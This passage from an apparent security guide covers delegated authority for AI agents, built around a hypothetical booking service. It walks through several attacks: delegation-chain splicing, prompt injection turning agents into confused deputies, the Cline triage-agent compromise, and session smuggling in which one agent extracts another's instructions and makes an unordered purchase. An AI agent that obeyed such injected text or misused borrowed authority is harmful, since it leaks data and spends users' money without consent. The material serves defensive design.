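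The authorization server signs the finished delegation chain, but the parties that delegate authority do not sign their own hops, so the service has to rely on the server for the chain's history. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 write-up whose analysis drew on two AI models, describes how that history can be false.

Suppose the business's accountant also has a billing agent, and a compromised support sub-agent finds the billing agent's credential in a shared log. The sub-agent sends it to the server together with the token from the developer's task. Both are genuine, but RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that they belong to the same delegation. The server issues a correctly signed token for the billing agent acting on the developer's behalf, a delegation that neither the developer nor the accountant arranged. If some service allows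 the billing agent more than it allows the sub-agent, the attacker gains that extra access as well as a false record.

The write-up rates this as critical for systems that rely on the chain, but the attack has demanding preconditions: a compromised agent, a second agent's credential and a server that accepts the pairing. A server that enforces `may_act` would refuse the pairing unless the developer's token named the billing agent. The write-up cites a related but different real case in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a backend service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from.

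UCAN and ZCAP would block this version of the attack, since the sub-agent would need the billing agent's private key and not just a token copied from a log. Token Exchange can provide some of the same protection if the deployment requires callers to prove that they hold a key. Signatures also have to bind the authorization to the request. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployment that signed the two separately, which let an adversary attach a different request to valid permissions. Using a single signature for both fixed the problem.

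Token Exchange with an enforced narrowing policy is probably enough for the booking service, where one developer would run the authorization server and every agent. Signed hops matter more when a chain crosses organisations that do not trust a common server, or when someone later needs the chain as evidence. Neither method helps if hostile text hijacks the sub-agent, because the sub-agent can then sign the attacker's request with its own key.

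### What attenuation guarantees, and under which assumptions

*Bounded Agents* adds prohibitions and budgets to the scope. It defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. At each hop, infrastructure outside the model combines the lender's scope with the scope allowed for the borrower's role:

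S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permissions can only shrink and the prohibitions can only accumulate. Each principal also has a budget for the damage it may do. The infrastructure gives every resource r an impact score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. A principal's reach is the set of resources in its scope whose score fits within its unspent budget:

Reach(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ limit(pᵢ) − spent(pᵢ)}

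The theorem is that Reach(pᵢ) ⊆ Reach(pᵢ₋₁) for every hop. It holds because the scope at each hop is a subset of the previous one, the limit never rises, and whatever the lender has already spent counts against the borrower's limit. Both sets in the intersection therefore shrink or stay the same.

Say a single booking scores 0.05 and the full bookings table 0.6. With a limit of 0.8 and 0.1 already used, the main agent has 0.7 left and can reach both. A sub-agent with a limit of 0.3 inherits the 0.1 already used and has 0.2 left. It can reach the single booking but not the table, even if its scope lists both.

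The result assumes that scopes never widen from one hop to the next, that spending carries over along the chain, and that the infrastructure scores each resource the same way for everyone. Even then, reach need not shrink, because a main agent that lends everything to its sub-agent still satisfies the theorem.

The theorem also compares each borrower only with its own lender. If an implementation gave two sub-agents separate copies of the remaining budget, each would pass the comparison, but together they could spend twice what was left. The developer should make them draw on one shared budget.

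More seriously for the booking service, Reach counts the resources in a principal's own scope but not what the sub-agent can obtain by asking the main agent. Miller and Shapiro described this as the difference between permission and authority. The bound covers requests to the main agent only if the main agent handles them under the sub-agent's scope.

*Bounded Agents* reports 99 test scenarios with chains of 2 to 8 hops, including attempts to widen a scope, exhaust a budget and use an expired grant. The implementation gave the expected result in all 99 (23 positive cases and 76 negative). These tests check that the program follows the author's rules, but they offer little evidence about whether a real deployment would satisfy the paper's assumptions. The proofs have not been machine-checked.

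### Two harmless grants can make a harmful one

An agent can leak confidential data only if it can both access the data and send it out. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email can therefore email the customer list to a stranger.

Attenuation cannot prevent this. The developer may read every record and write to anyone, so the developer's authority, σ₀, already included the harmful combination. Each grant is a subset of σ₀, and so is the union of the grants.

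The prohibited pairs of actions in X address this problem. The enforcement point keeps a history of the session and refuses an agent's request to send something outside once that agent has read confidential data. Some attacks avoid a prohibited pair by adding a step. For example, an agent might read a record, write it to a file and send the file through an internal channel. *Bounded Agents* addresses these attacks by also prohibiting certain sequences of three or more actions.

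A second theorem is that no permitted series of actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that every such outcome depends on at least one pair in X, X stays fixed during the session, and the enforcement point handles requests one at a time. If it checked two sub-agents' requests at the same time, one sub-agent might read and the other send before either action appeared in the history.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool outputs, the full list of forbidden action combinations blocked all 544 data-stealing cases. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of those cases succeeded. Even the full list let through 60.4% of the 510 cases in which a single permitted action caused the harm, because there was no combination to forbid.

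In a further test, the author inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model were already compromised. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the defence, depending on the category, and in none with it. The defence also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

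The booking service is a hard case for this method because the support sub-agent's job is to read a booking and then email a customer. A rule against reading followed by sending would block that job. *Bounded Agents* allows a task declared in advance to lift the ban on a pair of actions, but lifting this ban would remove the protection where the service needs it.

A better solution is to define the action types more finely. "Read the sender's own booking" can be a different type from "read any other customer record", and only the second has to be incompatible with sending mail. The bookings service would need a verified sender address to tell the two apart. The history also covers only one session, so an agent can get past the rule by reading in one session and sending in the next. If the sub-agent has long-term memory, the drawing should therefore show it as a route between sessions.

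### How far the 2026 drafts have got

Several groups are trying to extend these standards to agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and a draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop the text, but adoption does not make the draft a standard.

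The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is the furthest along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of the originators, gives the reason: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft, and a working-group version had replaced the original by September 2026. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on it with rules for platforms that run many agents for each customer, but is still an individual draft.

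Other drafts deal with the chain itself and identify much the same gap in RFC 8693 as its critics do. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no interoperable rules for validating a delegation path, and proposes six profiles that differ in how much of the chain they disclose and verify. An April draft with six such profiles, posted by the IETF (2026), specifies when earlier actors would become authoritative. The booking service could then take account of the sub-agent's place in the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes representing actors consistently across several kinds of token. The first version of that draft expired on 1 November 2026.

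Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth, so a product's claim to support it is ambiguous. Dick Hardt's AAuth Protocol, also an Internet-Draft, adds a "mission" that is passed along with the authority and describes its purpose. Bucci and colleagues welcome this but report that the protocol does not currently support attenuated delegation, which is a serious limitation for chains of agents. A developer building the booking service today would have to use RFC 8693 or one of the attenuable formats and write the narrowing policy separately.

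### Questions to ask at each hop

The table applies the questions to the deployment as it was before the bookings service, when the password was in the settings file and a support sub-agent sent free-text requests to the main agent.

| Question | Developer to main agent | Main agent to support sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lender hold what it lends? | Yes | Yes, through the email plugin |
| Whose name does the borrower act under? | The product's, in the database | The developer's, in every reply |
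| What states the scope? | Nothing beyond the password's own permissions | The sub-agent's list of tools |
| What checks that the scope is no wider than the lender's? | Nothing | Nothing, once the sub-agent asks the main agent for help |
| How far can the borrower pass the authority on? | To any program it starts | To nobody directly |
| Who could use a copy of the credential? | Anyone who can connect to the database | Anyone who can connect to the mailbox, if the plugin stores a password |
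| What can the borrower do by combining its grants? | Read every record and send it anywhere | Email out any record that the main agent returns |
| Which scope applies when a request comes back to the lender? | The developer's own judgement | The main agent's full scope |
| What ends the grant? | A new password | Removal of the plugin |

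## Finding confused-deputy failures

When the support sub-agent asks for a record, the main agent looks it up with the developer's full access, even if a stranger's email prompted the request. If the stranger obtains someone else's record that way, the main agent has acted as a confused deputy. A permissions review can easily miss this kind of failure because somebody meant to grant every permission involved.

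### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from a "nearly true story" that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told in 1988 about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
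3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system saw the licence and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No access check failed, because the system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, and it could. The compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

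Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the programmers wrote that code before SYSX had its name, and some users had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse only BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The programmers' debugging code was correct until somebody else added the licence.

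The same can happen in the booking service when the developer saves another key in the settings file. The agent hasn't changed, but an email that was harmless before can now lead it to access whatever the new key opens.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", meaning choose which of its two authorities to use. Under the user's authority, the compiler's attempt to open BILL would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protection too. The main agent makes the same kind of switch when it follows the previous section's advice and uses only the sub-agent's narrower scope to answer the sub-agent. This helps, but a single "support" authority still covers every customer's booking, when the authority ought to differ for each customer.

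Four conditions produced the failure:

- The program held authority that the requester lacked.
- The requester could influence how the program used it, in this case by naming a file.
- The program did not specify which authority it was using for which purpose.
- The check at the resource considered only the program's permissions.

All four conditions hold in the default booking service. The main agent has the database password, a customer's email can contain any booking number, every query uses the same login, and PostgreSQL checks only that login.

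### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's remedy is to give the compiler a capability for STAT and have each user pass it a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output, so the compiler no longer needs file names. A user who cannot write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro trace the remedy to two properties of a system. The weaker property, *no ambient authority*, means that a program must select the authority it uses. The stronger one, *no designation without authority*, means that identifying a resource always conveys the right to use it. The stronger property implies the weaker one because identifying a resource then also selects the authority. The paper describes the confused-deputy problem as "hopeless" without the weaker property and gives its best rating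 to systems that also have the stronger one.

The comparison with keys shows why avoiding ambient authority isn't enough. Someone with a ring of keys can choose which key to use, so the authority is not ambient. But if a stranger points to a door and the holder tries every key until one fits, the stranger has still borrowed the holder's access. To be safe, the holder has to remember what each key is for.

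An access token for the bookings service is a key in this sense. The agent selects a token that allows it to move bookings, then adds the booking number as a separate argument. The permission came from the developer and the number came from the email, so they arrived by the separate routes that Miller and colleagues warn about. An attenuated token, limited to one booking, would combine the two. For instance, the service could put an unguessable link in each confirmation email and require customers to send it back with any request for a change. A stranger would not have the link for another customer's booking, but anyone who received a forwarded copy of the confirmation would also receive the capability.

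Miller and colleagues concede that "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". The concession matters more than it may seem to.

### What capabilities cannot prevent

In 2016 Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities do not guarantee freedom from confused-deputy attacks. Their paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, also gave what they believe to be the first formal definition of that freedom. Surapani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" if components can exercise only the authority in the references they hold.

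They work in a small programming language in which different parts of a program run with different authority. One part is left blank for the attacker's code. The analyst lists the memory locations that the attacker wants to change. Starting from a given state of memory, the program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserts, every listed location *r* meets at least one of these conditions when the program finishes:

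1. **No adversary control:** *r* would have ended with the same value whatever code the attacker had inserted.
2. **Direct adversary write:** the attacker, running alone with only its own authority, could have put that value in *r*.

If the first condition holds, the attacker had no influence over the result. If the second holds, the attacker did not need a deputy.

The booking service gives a small example. Suppose that customers cannot set refunds themselves, and consider three programs that act on a customer's email:

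```
A:  date[booking number in email] := date in email
B:  refund[4417] := amount in email
C:  if email mentions illness
        then refund[4417] := 50
        else refund[4417] := 0
```

In program A, a customer can give the number of someone else's booking. Capabilities prevent this, because the customer would have to supply a capability for that booking. Rajani and colleagues call this requirement explicit designation.

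In program B, the deputy already holds the capability for the refund on booking 4417, the correct booking. But it refunds whatever amount the customer writes, whether 50 or 500, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because customers have no authority to set refunds. A capability check does not detect the problem, since the deputy is using its own capability on the right record. Rajani and colleagues compare their version of this case to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command.

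Program C copies nothing from the email, but the email determines the refund. Again, both conditions fail and capabilities do not help. The paper classes cases like B and C as implicit designation.

Capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if the privileged code neither contains a capability for a location the attacker wants nor finds one in memory at the start. Rajani and colleagues say this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The restriction would be just as impractical for an agent, which is useful because it holds capabilities that its correspondents lack.

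#### Tracking influence instead

As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues label each value with the least trusted source that affected it, and refuse to write a value with a low label to a protected location. Tracking only copied values stops program B but not program C. Also tracking the conditions that decide which branch runs stops both. They prove that this full version prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language, with no restriction on programs.

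The full version enforces a stricter property called information-flow integrity, under which untrusted data cannot affect protected data at all. Every program with that property is free of confused-deputy attacks, but a program can be free of them without having it. The paper's example is a program that copies an untrusted location into a protected one and leaves no place for an attacker's code. The program violates integrity, which is defined by comparing runs that start from different memory contents, but it passes the confused-deputy definition, which fixes the starting memory and varies only the attacker's code. In the booking service, the agent could violate integrity without any attack by copying an old typing error from a customer's note into an invoice.

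Full tracking also blocks harmless programs, including some that are meant to influence protected data. In the version of the compiler story that Rajani and colleagues use, the compiler also writes a billing file, and the size of the user's source file can legitimately affect the bill. They therefore let a programmer *endorse* a piece of code, which exempts it from the definition. Endorsement does not show that the code is correct, so if the developer endorses a function that checks the sender and moves one booking, someone still has to review that function by hand.

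A language model behaves most like program C, because any sentence it reads may affect which action it takes next. Full tracking would therefore stop the main agent from writing to any protected record after it had read a customer's email, except through endorsed functions. This rule is severe, but developers could accept it if the service had a few such functions, and it would show them which code most needs review.

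The formal definition covers only changes to data. To cover leaks, the analyst needs to also ask whether the customer could have obtained the same information without the agent's help.

### Is prompt injection a confused deputy?

Surapani and colleagues say that an agent is a confused deputy when text from a tool, such as an email in an inbox, gains the authority of the human user. They acknowledge three differences from Hardy's compiler: a probabilistic model makes the decision, several people and programs share the chain of authority, and the attacker's request arrives as content rather than as an explicit call.

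On this view, the damage depends much more on how much authority the agent has at that moment than on how clever the text is. The defence is to require an independent check before untrusted text can lead to a sensitive action. One proposal is to remove an agent's write access once it has read untrusted content, until someone authorises it again. Applied literally, this rule would make the support sub-agent ask for approval before every reply, so a developer would probably have to apply it only to database changes.

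Bucci and colleagues call prompt injection "the semantic analog of the confused deputy" because the attack works on the meaning of an instruction and need not violate any access control. Access rules alone are therefore not enough, since an enforcement point can check whether an action is permitted but not whether a hostile instruction produced it. They want each grant to state its purpose, so that the agent's actions can be checked against that purpose as they happen. This could catch misuse that stays within the agent's permissions, but judging purpose is hard. In Patil's stress test, most of the reworded malicious subtasks got past the model meant to judge them.

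A narrower definition comes from Alan Karp, a contributor to the same draft. In a July 2026 mailing-list thread, Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked whether anyone had proved such attacks impossible in a capability system. Douglas Crockford offered the case of a deputy that hands over its private key when a miscreant asks for it. Karp replied that this was not a confused deputy, which "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". The thread did not discuss prompt injection, so the application to it here is an inference. Some injections would meet Karp's definition and others would not:

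| What a customer's email gets the agent to do | Did the customer designate the resource? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Move another customer's booking, identified by number | Yes | Requiring a capability for that booking |
| Record a refund of 500 instead of 50 on the customer's own booking | No, the agent chose the right record | Checking the amount against the invoice |
| Reply with the database password | No, by analogy with the private key | Keeping the password where the agent cannot read it |

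The broad view is better for finding failures, because an analyst who looked only for designated resources would miss the refund and the password. Karp's definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because it identifies the cases that capabilities can fix. Rajani and colleagues' formal definition is closer to the broad view, since it counts the false refund as a confused-deputy attack.

Other replies in the thread show that a deputy can be vulnerable even when it uses capabilities. William Leslie pointed out that a deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. A language-model agent with a dozen tools does much the same when an email influences which tool it calls. Replacing the database password with a set of capabilities would reduce what the main agent could reach, but an email could still influence which one it used.

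Mark Miller replied that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only through capabilities, though many ordinary deputies cannot meet this restriction. His looser rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids rights amplification, which means combining separate pieces of authority to get more than they provide individually. The main agent in the booking service fails the stricter test because a customer can identify a record with just a sentence.

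### When one agent asks another

The deputy and the requester can both be agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* gives an example based on Karp's work. Alice tells her agent Bob, which provides a backup service, to copy X to Y. Bob passes the job to Carol's copying service. Alice then changes the destination to Z, which she has no right to overwrite. If Z belongs to Carol, her service overwrites her own data. If Z belongs to someone else and the service can write to it, Alice has changed that person's data without having access to it.

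Authenticating Alice, Bob and Carol would not help, because all of them are who they claim to be. The request has to include Alice's own authority over Z. If she must send a capability for the destination, she cannot request a copy to a place where she isn't allowed to write.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar path through a company's agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which needs only read access. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with its own valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the sub-agent but cannot detect that a stranger's message started the process.

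In that example, the agent that reads the mail has little authority and asks a more powerful one for help. The booking service has the same arrangement. The support sub-agent could ask the main agent for "the invoices for this customer" and supply a name from the email. Unless the main agent receives evidence of which customer wrote, it cannot tell whether the request is proper. A summary written by the sub-agent is poor evidence, since the customer's text may have influenced it too.

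### The Cline compromise

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers of the open-source coding agent added an automated workflow in December 2025 that used Claude to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the triage agent could run shell commands while analysing it. Khan (2026) warned in *Clinejection* that this let anyone with an account compromise Cline's releases and reach millions of developers.

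Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, but the maintainers did not act until Khan published it on 9 February. They removed the workflow within 30 minutes of that. But while replacing their credentials, they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line version of Cline. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish an altered version.

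That version also installed OpenClaw, the same agent that the booking service uses, but contained no malicious code. It was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security company, reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower than the 4,000 that some accounts give, because one machine can download a package more than once.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) investigated who was responsible. An unknown GitHub account had opened a hostile issue in late January, apparently after finding Khan's test material in a public repository. Khan denied owning the account. Bargury attributes the later publication to the account's owner with high confidence and thinks the evidence is consistent with a bug hunter's demonstration. Cline refers only to a third party.

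| Stage | Who steered it | Whose authority did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting issues | The unknown account, through the text of an issue | The triage workflow's, which included a shell |
| Preparing the nightly release | The same account, through storage that both workflows shared | The release workflow's, which included the publishing credentials |
| Publishing the altered version | Whoever held the stolen token | Cline's, on npm |

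The triage agent was a confused deputy, and the release workflow was effectively one too. The publication was ordinary credential theft, because the person who held the token could publish without a deputy.

A reviewer who looked only at the triage workflow's permissions could easily have approved it, because it could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code or publish anything. However, it shared storage with a workflow that could publish. Cline's maintainers later compared the arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access", which is a useful way to describe a tool call in a threat model. For the booking service, the equivalent would be giving every customer a shell on the developer's workstation.

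### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack in which an agent that receives a request steers the agent that sent it. In the demonstration, a research assistant attacked a financial assistant on another system that had access to a user's portfolio. The two agents communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents converse over several turns.

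In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on market news, and the financial assistant passed the request to a remote research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of questions that looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant's replies disclosed its instructions, the details of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second demonstration, the research assistant added instructions during the exchange that led the financial assistant to use the user's authority to buy 10 shares the user had not ordered.

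Unit 42 used a developer's interface to make the hidden turns visible, whereas an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the finished news summary. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use and found no flaw in A2A itself. The report shows through two worked examples that the attack is possible, but gives no success rate. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products against such attacks.

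The purchase fits Karp's definition, because the remote agent specified what to buy. The leak is closer to the private-key example. Both cases matter when an analyst draws the arrows between agents, because a reply can carry instructions as easily as a request can. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as in the booking service. That is only limited protection here, because a customer's email could take over the support sub-agent even if the developer installed nothing hostile.

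### Checking every tool call

The analyst can now go through the booking service one tool call at a time:

1. List every kind of call that each agent can make. Treat the shell as several entries, such as querying the database, reading a file and contacting another computer, because a single shell permission covers all of them.
2. For each call, write down who named the target. If the model chose it, find the text from which it could have taken the name.
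3. Write down whose permission the receiving system will check.
4. Write down who wrote the text that prompted the call. Include everyone whose text was in the model's input.
5. For each person in steps 2 and 4, ask whether different text from that person could have changed the result, and whether that person could have obtained the same result without the agent. If the answers are "yes" and "no", the call is a possible confused-deputy failure.
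6. Note how the person influences the call. If they name the target, a capability or an ownership check may be enough. If they influence a value or the choice of action, the call needs a limit on what the agent can do, whatever the text says.

The table applies these steps to the default deployment with the support sub-agent added. The main agent still has the database password.

| Tool call | Who named the target? | Whose permission? | Who wrote the text? | Finding |
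|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the latest sign-ups for the developer | Developer | The product's database account | Developer | No failure in this call, but the rows it returns contain customers' text |
| Look up a booking to answer an email | Customer, by giving a number | The product's database account | Customer and sub-agent | Possible failure: the booking may belong to someone else |
| Move a booking to Thursday | Customer | The product's database account | Customer and sub-agent | Possible failure: check the owner and the new date |
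| Send a reply | Customer, through the sender's address | The developer's mailbox | Customer, and authors of any database text the main agent returned | Possible failure: the reply may contain other customers' data |
| Run a command suggested by a web page | The page's author | The developer's account on the workstation | Developer and the page's author | Possible failure: the page's author could borrow the whole shell |
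| Cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days | Developer, though the model writes the condition | The product's database account | Developer | No confused deputy |

In the first row's call, the main agent reads text that customers partly wrote, so they become authors of every later call in the session. The analyst should therefore repeat step 4 after each call that returns outside text, even when the developer started the task.

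The procedure would not catch the failure in the last row, where the agent left out the word "unpaid", because no one borrowed anyone else's authority.

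## Checking whether a grant still holds when it is used

The search for confused deputies accepts each permission as it stands when the agent makes the call, so it would miss a permission that the developer granted for a good reason in November but that has had no purpose since.

Bucci and colleagues built their draft threat model around this problem. They assume that nobody has broken in and the infrastructure works as designed, then look for ways delegated authority can still fail. They argue from cases and don't measure how often the failures occur or whether the proposed remedies work, so an analyst can use their catalogue to find problems but not to rank them.

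### Five kinds of failure

| Authority is not properly... | What goes wrong | In the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The grant is wider or lasts longer than the task needs | The agent that moves one booking holds a password that can delete the whole table |
| Attested | No verifiable record connects the action to the grant behind it | The database log shows the product's account but not who asked for a cancellation |
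| Enforced | A rule exists, but nothing applies it when the agent acts | The instructions limit the agent to the sender's records, and PostgreSQL returns any row |
| Authenticated | The system mistakes who is acting, or treats a valid login as proof that the party should still be acting | An outsider with the developer's Telegram session gives the agent orders |
| Interpreted | The agent has the authority but misreads what the person meant | The agent cancels all old bookings instead of the unpaid ones |

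The last category covers the mistaken cancellation. Some faults fit several categories. For example, the password grants too much access, and it also lets the agent get around a rule that nothing enforces. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that the failures rarely occur alone.

In one of their cases, a person and an agent wrote a formal IETF draft about this gap and submitted it through GitHub without the working group's authorization. The contributor's access was valid, but nothing checked whether the group wanted the submission. The case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

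### From a swapped file to a withdrawn grant

Bucci and colleagues argue that time makes all five failures worse. Systems usually check authority when they issue a credential or open a session, but that authority may have changed by the time an agent uses it. The researchers call this "Governance TOCTOU", after time of check to time of use, a much older software flaw.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of that flaw. A privileged program checks that a user may access a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one. The check was correct, but the program opens a different file from the one it checked. Programmers can avoid this by working through a handle, which keeps pointing to the same file, or by combining the check and the use in one operation.

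Agents leave a longer gap between check and use because a model may take several seconds to choose an action after reading something. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from an agent benchmark and judged that 56 contained a check that could go out of date before the agent relied on it. Their three defences together reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%, but merging pairs of tool calls cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

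Jiang and colleagues found the flaw to be widespread in ten open-source browser agents. For example, an agent might click on an advertisement that had loaded over the button it had chosen. Rechecking the page just before the click cut the time in which this could happen from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but did not eliminate it. The July 2026 review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only these two papers on the subject.

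Both studies deal with changes in the data that an agent works on. Bucci and colleagues extend the idea to changes in the authority itself. When the bookings service moves a booking, it can check for both in a single database statement:

```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET    date = :new_date
WHERE  id = :booking
  AND  owner = :verified_sender
  AND  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM grants
               WHERE id = :grant AND status = 'active');
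```

The statement changes nothing if the booking has a new owner or someone has withdrawn the grant. However, the `status` column is hard to keep correct. A database can record who owns a booking, but it won't show that the developer no longer needs a job done unless someone enters that information. Combining check and use solves the file problem because the operating system can always determine which file it is opening, whereas no component of the booking service can determine what the developer wants in the same way.

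### A refund grant that outlived its job

Suppose a billing fault charged 40 customers twice in October. The developer asks the support sub-agent to repay them and gives it permission to issue refunds. The sub-agent's tokens last an hour, and the authorization server renews them automatically.

| Time in 2026 | What happens | Does the token work? | Does the reason still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 09:00 | The developer grants the permission, with no end date | Yes | Yes |
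| Friday 6 November, 16:00 | The last of the 40 customers receives a refund | Yes | No |
| Tuesday 1 December, 14:10 | Another customer falsely reports a double charge, and the sub-agent issues a refund | Yes | No |
| Wednesday 2 December, 10:00 | The developer notices and withdraws the grant, so the server stops renewing tokens | Yes, until 10:40 | No |
| Wednesday 2 December, 10:25 | A second false report leads to a refund, which the payment process queues | Yes | No |
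| Wednesday 2 December, 11:00 | The payment process pays the queued refund without checking the grant | No, but nothing checks it | No |

Bucci and colleagues call a delegation without a defined end a standing grant. They call the period after 6 November "ghost execution", when the task is over but valid credentials still authorise actions. The delay on 2 December is revocation lag, which occurs here because the bookings service checks only the token's signature and expiry time and does not check with the server that the grant still exists.

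The grant remained valid for nearly 26 days after its purpose had ended, and the token kept working for 40 minutes after the grant ended. Faster revocation would have shortened only the 40-minute delay. Short-lived tokens did not shorten the 26 days because the server kept renewing them. As Bucci and colleagues put it, refreshing a token at 3 a.m. does not re-authorise a mission that someone set up at 9 a.m.

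*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a simple budget for operations after revocation. An agent that performs *v* operations an hour can perform about *v* × (token lifetime + delivery delay) operations on withdrawn authority. With 12 refunds an hour, one-hour tokens and a five-minute delay, the agent could issue 13 refunds after revocation. The developer can use this figure to choose a token lifetime, but it excludes operations performed in the weeks before anyone thought of revoking the grant.

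Asking the server before every refund would remove most of the lag, but not all of it, because a withdrawal and a request may travel through the system at the same time with neither clearly first. Bucci and colleagues accept this race as unavoidable, but they want every enforcement point to require the current state of a grant before acting, so that the race is the only gap left.

#### Ending a grant with its job

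Bucci and colleagues hold that a grant should end when its justification does, with an expiry date as a backstop. Ending a grant this way requires an event that a program can recognise. For *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor for coding agents in which a written contract specifies such events in advance. An agent might get access to a second source file while it makes a change, and lose it when the tests pass. The agent cannot reopen the grant by saying that it still needs the file.

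Santos-Grueiro compared the monitor with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. Both completed the tasks equally well, so revoking access did not reduce performance on these tasks. After the grants should have ended, the monitor rejected all 10 attempts to reuse them, while the other version allowed all 10. This difference follows closely from the design, and it does not show how often an agent would attempt such reuse unprompted.

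The closing event for the refunds could be the fortieth repayment. A better grant would list the 40 invoices and allow one refund for each, so it would run out without anyone having to end it.

Such a grant needs a shared record of what the agents have already used. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a valid credential may authorise an action that another agent, or an earlier attempt, has already completed. For example, if a refund request times out, the sub-agent does not know whether the customer has the money. Services usually recognise a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same when a program retries. But an agent may change its plan and send two half-refunds, which the identifier would not match. A refund limit attached to the invoice would still prevent an overpayment.

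### Agents and jobs left running

Stopping the main agent does not necessarily stop the work it started. The support sub-agent has its own token and may continue without a supervisor. Zhou and Zhang mention a less obvious case, in which a sub-agent continues with the old plan after its supervisor has adopted a new one.

Work can also continue after every agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations among the things a task can leave behind. In the paper's main example, the controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited. But a remote queue has already accepted a message, and another program acts on it later. The 11:00 refund went out in the same way.

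In the proposed remedy, the root of the authority first withdraws the grant so that nobody can issue anything new under it. Each system that produces a final effect then sets up a fence, after which it refuses any request that depends on the old grant. To use this remedy, the developer would have to attach the grant's identifier to every queued refund and make the payment process check that identifier before paying.

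In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late, already scheduled action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only withdrew the grant. Two runs that added the fence rejected it, as did one run after a restart and one involving a stale process. The suite is small and uses no real outside providers, but it gives a concrete reason to distrust a "cancelled" message.

Zhu and Wang also do not treat a missing response as success. Their protocol reports the old authority as finished, still partly live, or indeterminate, and a timeout cannot change an indeterminate result to finished. If an outside payment company cannot tell the developer what happened to a refund, the developer should keep that refund on a list of open cases.

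### Revoking one path among several

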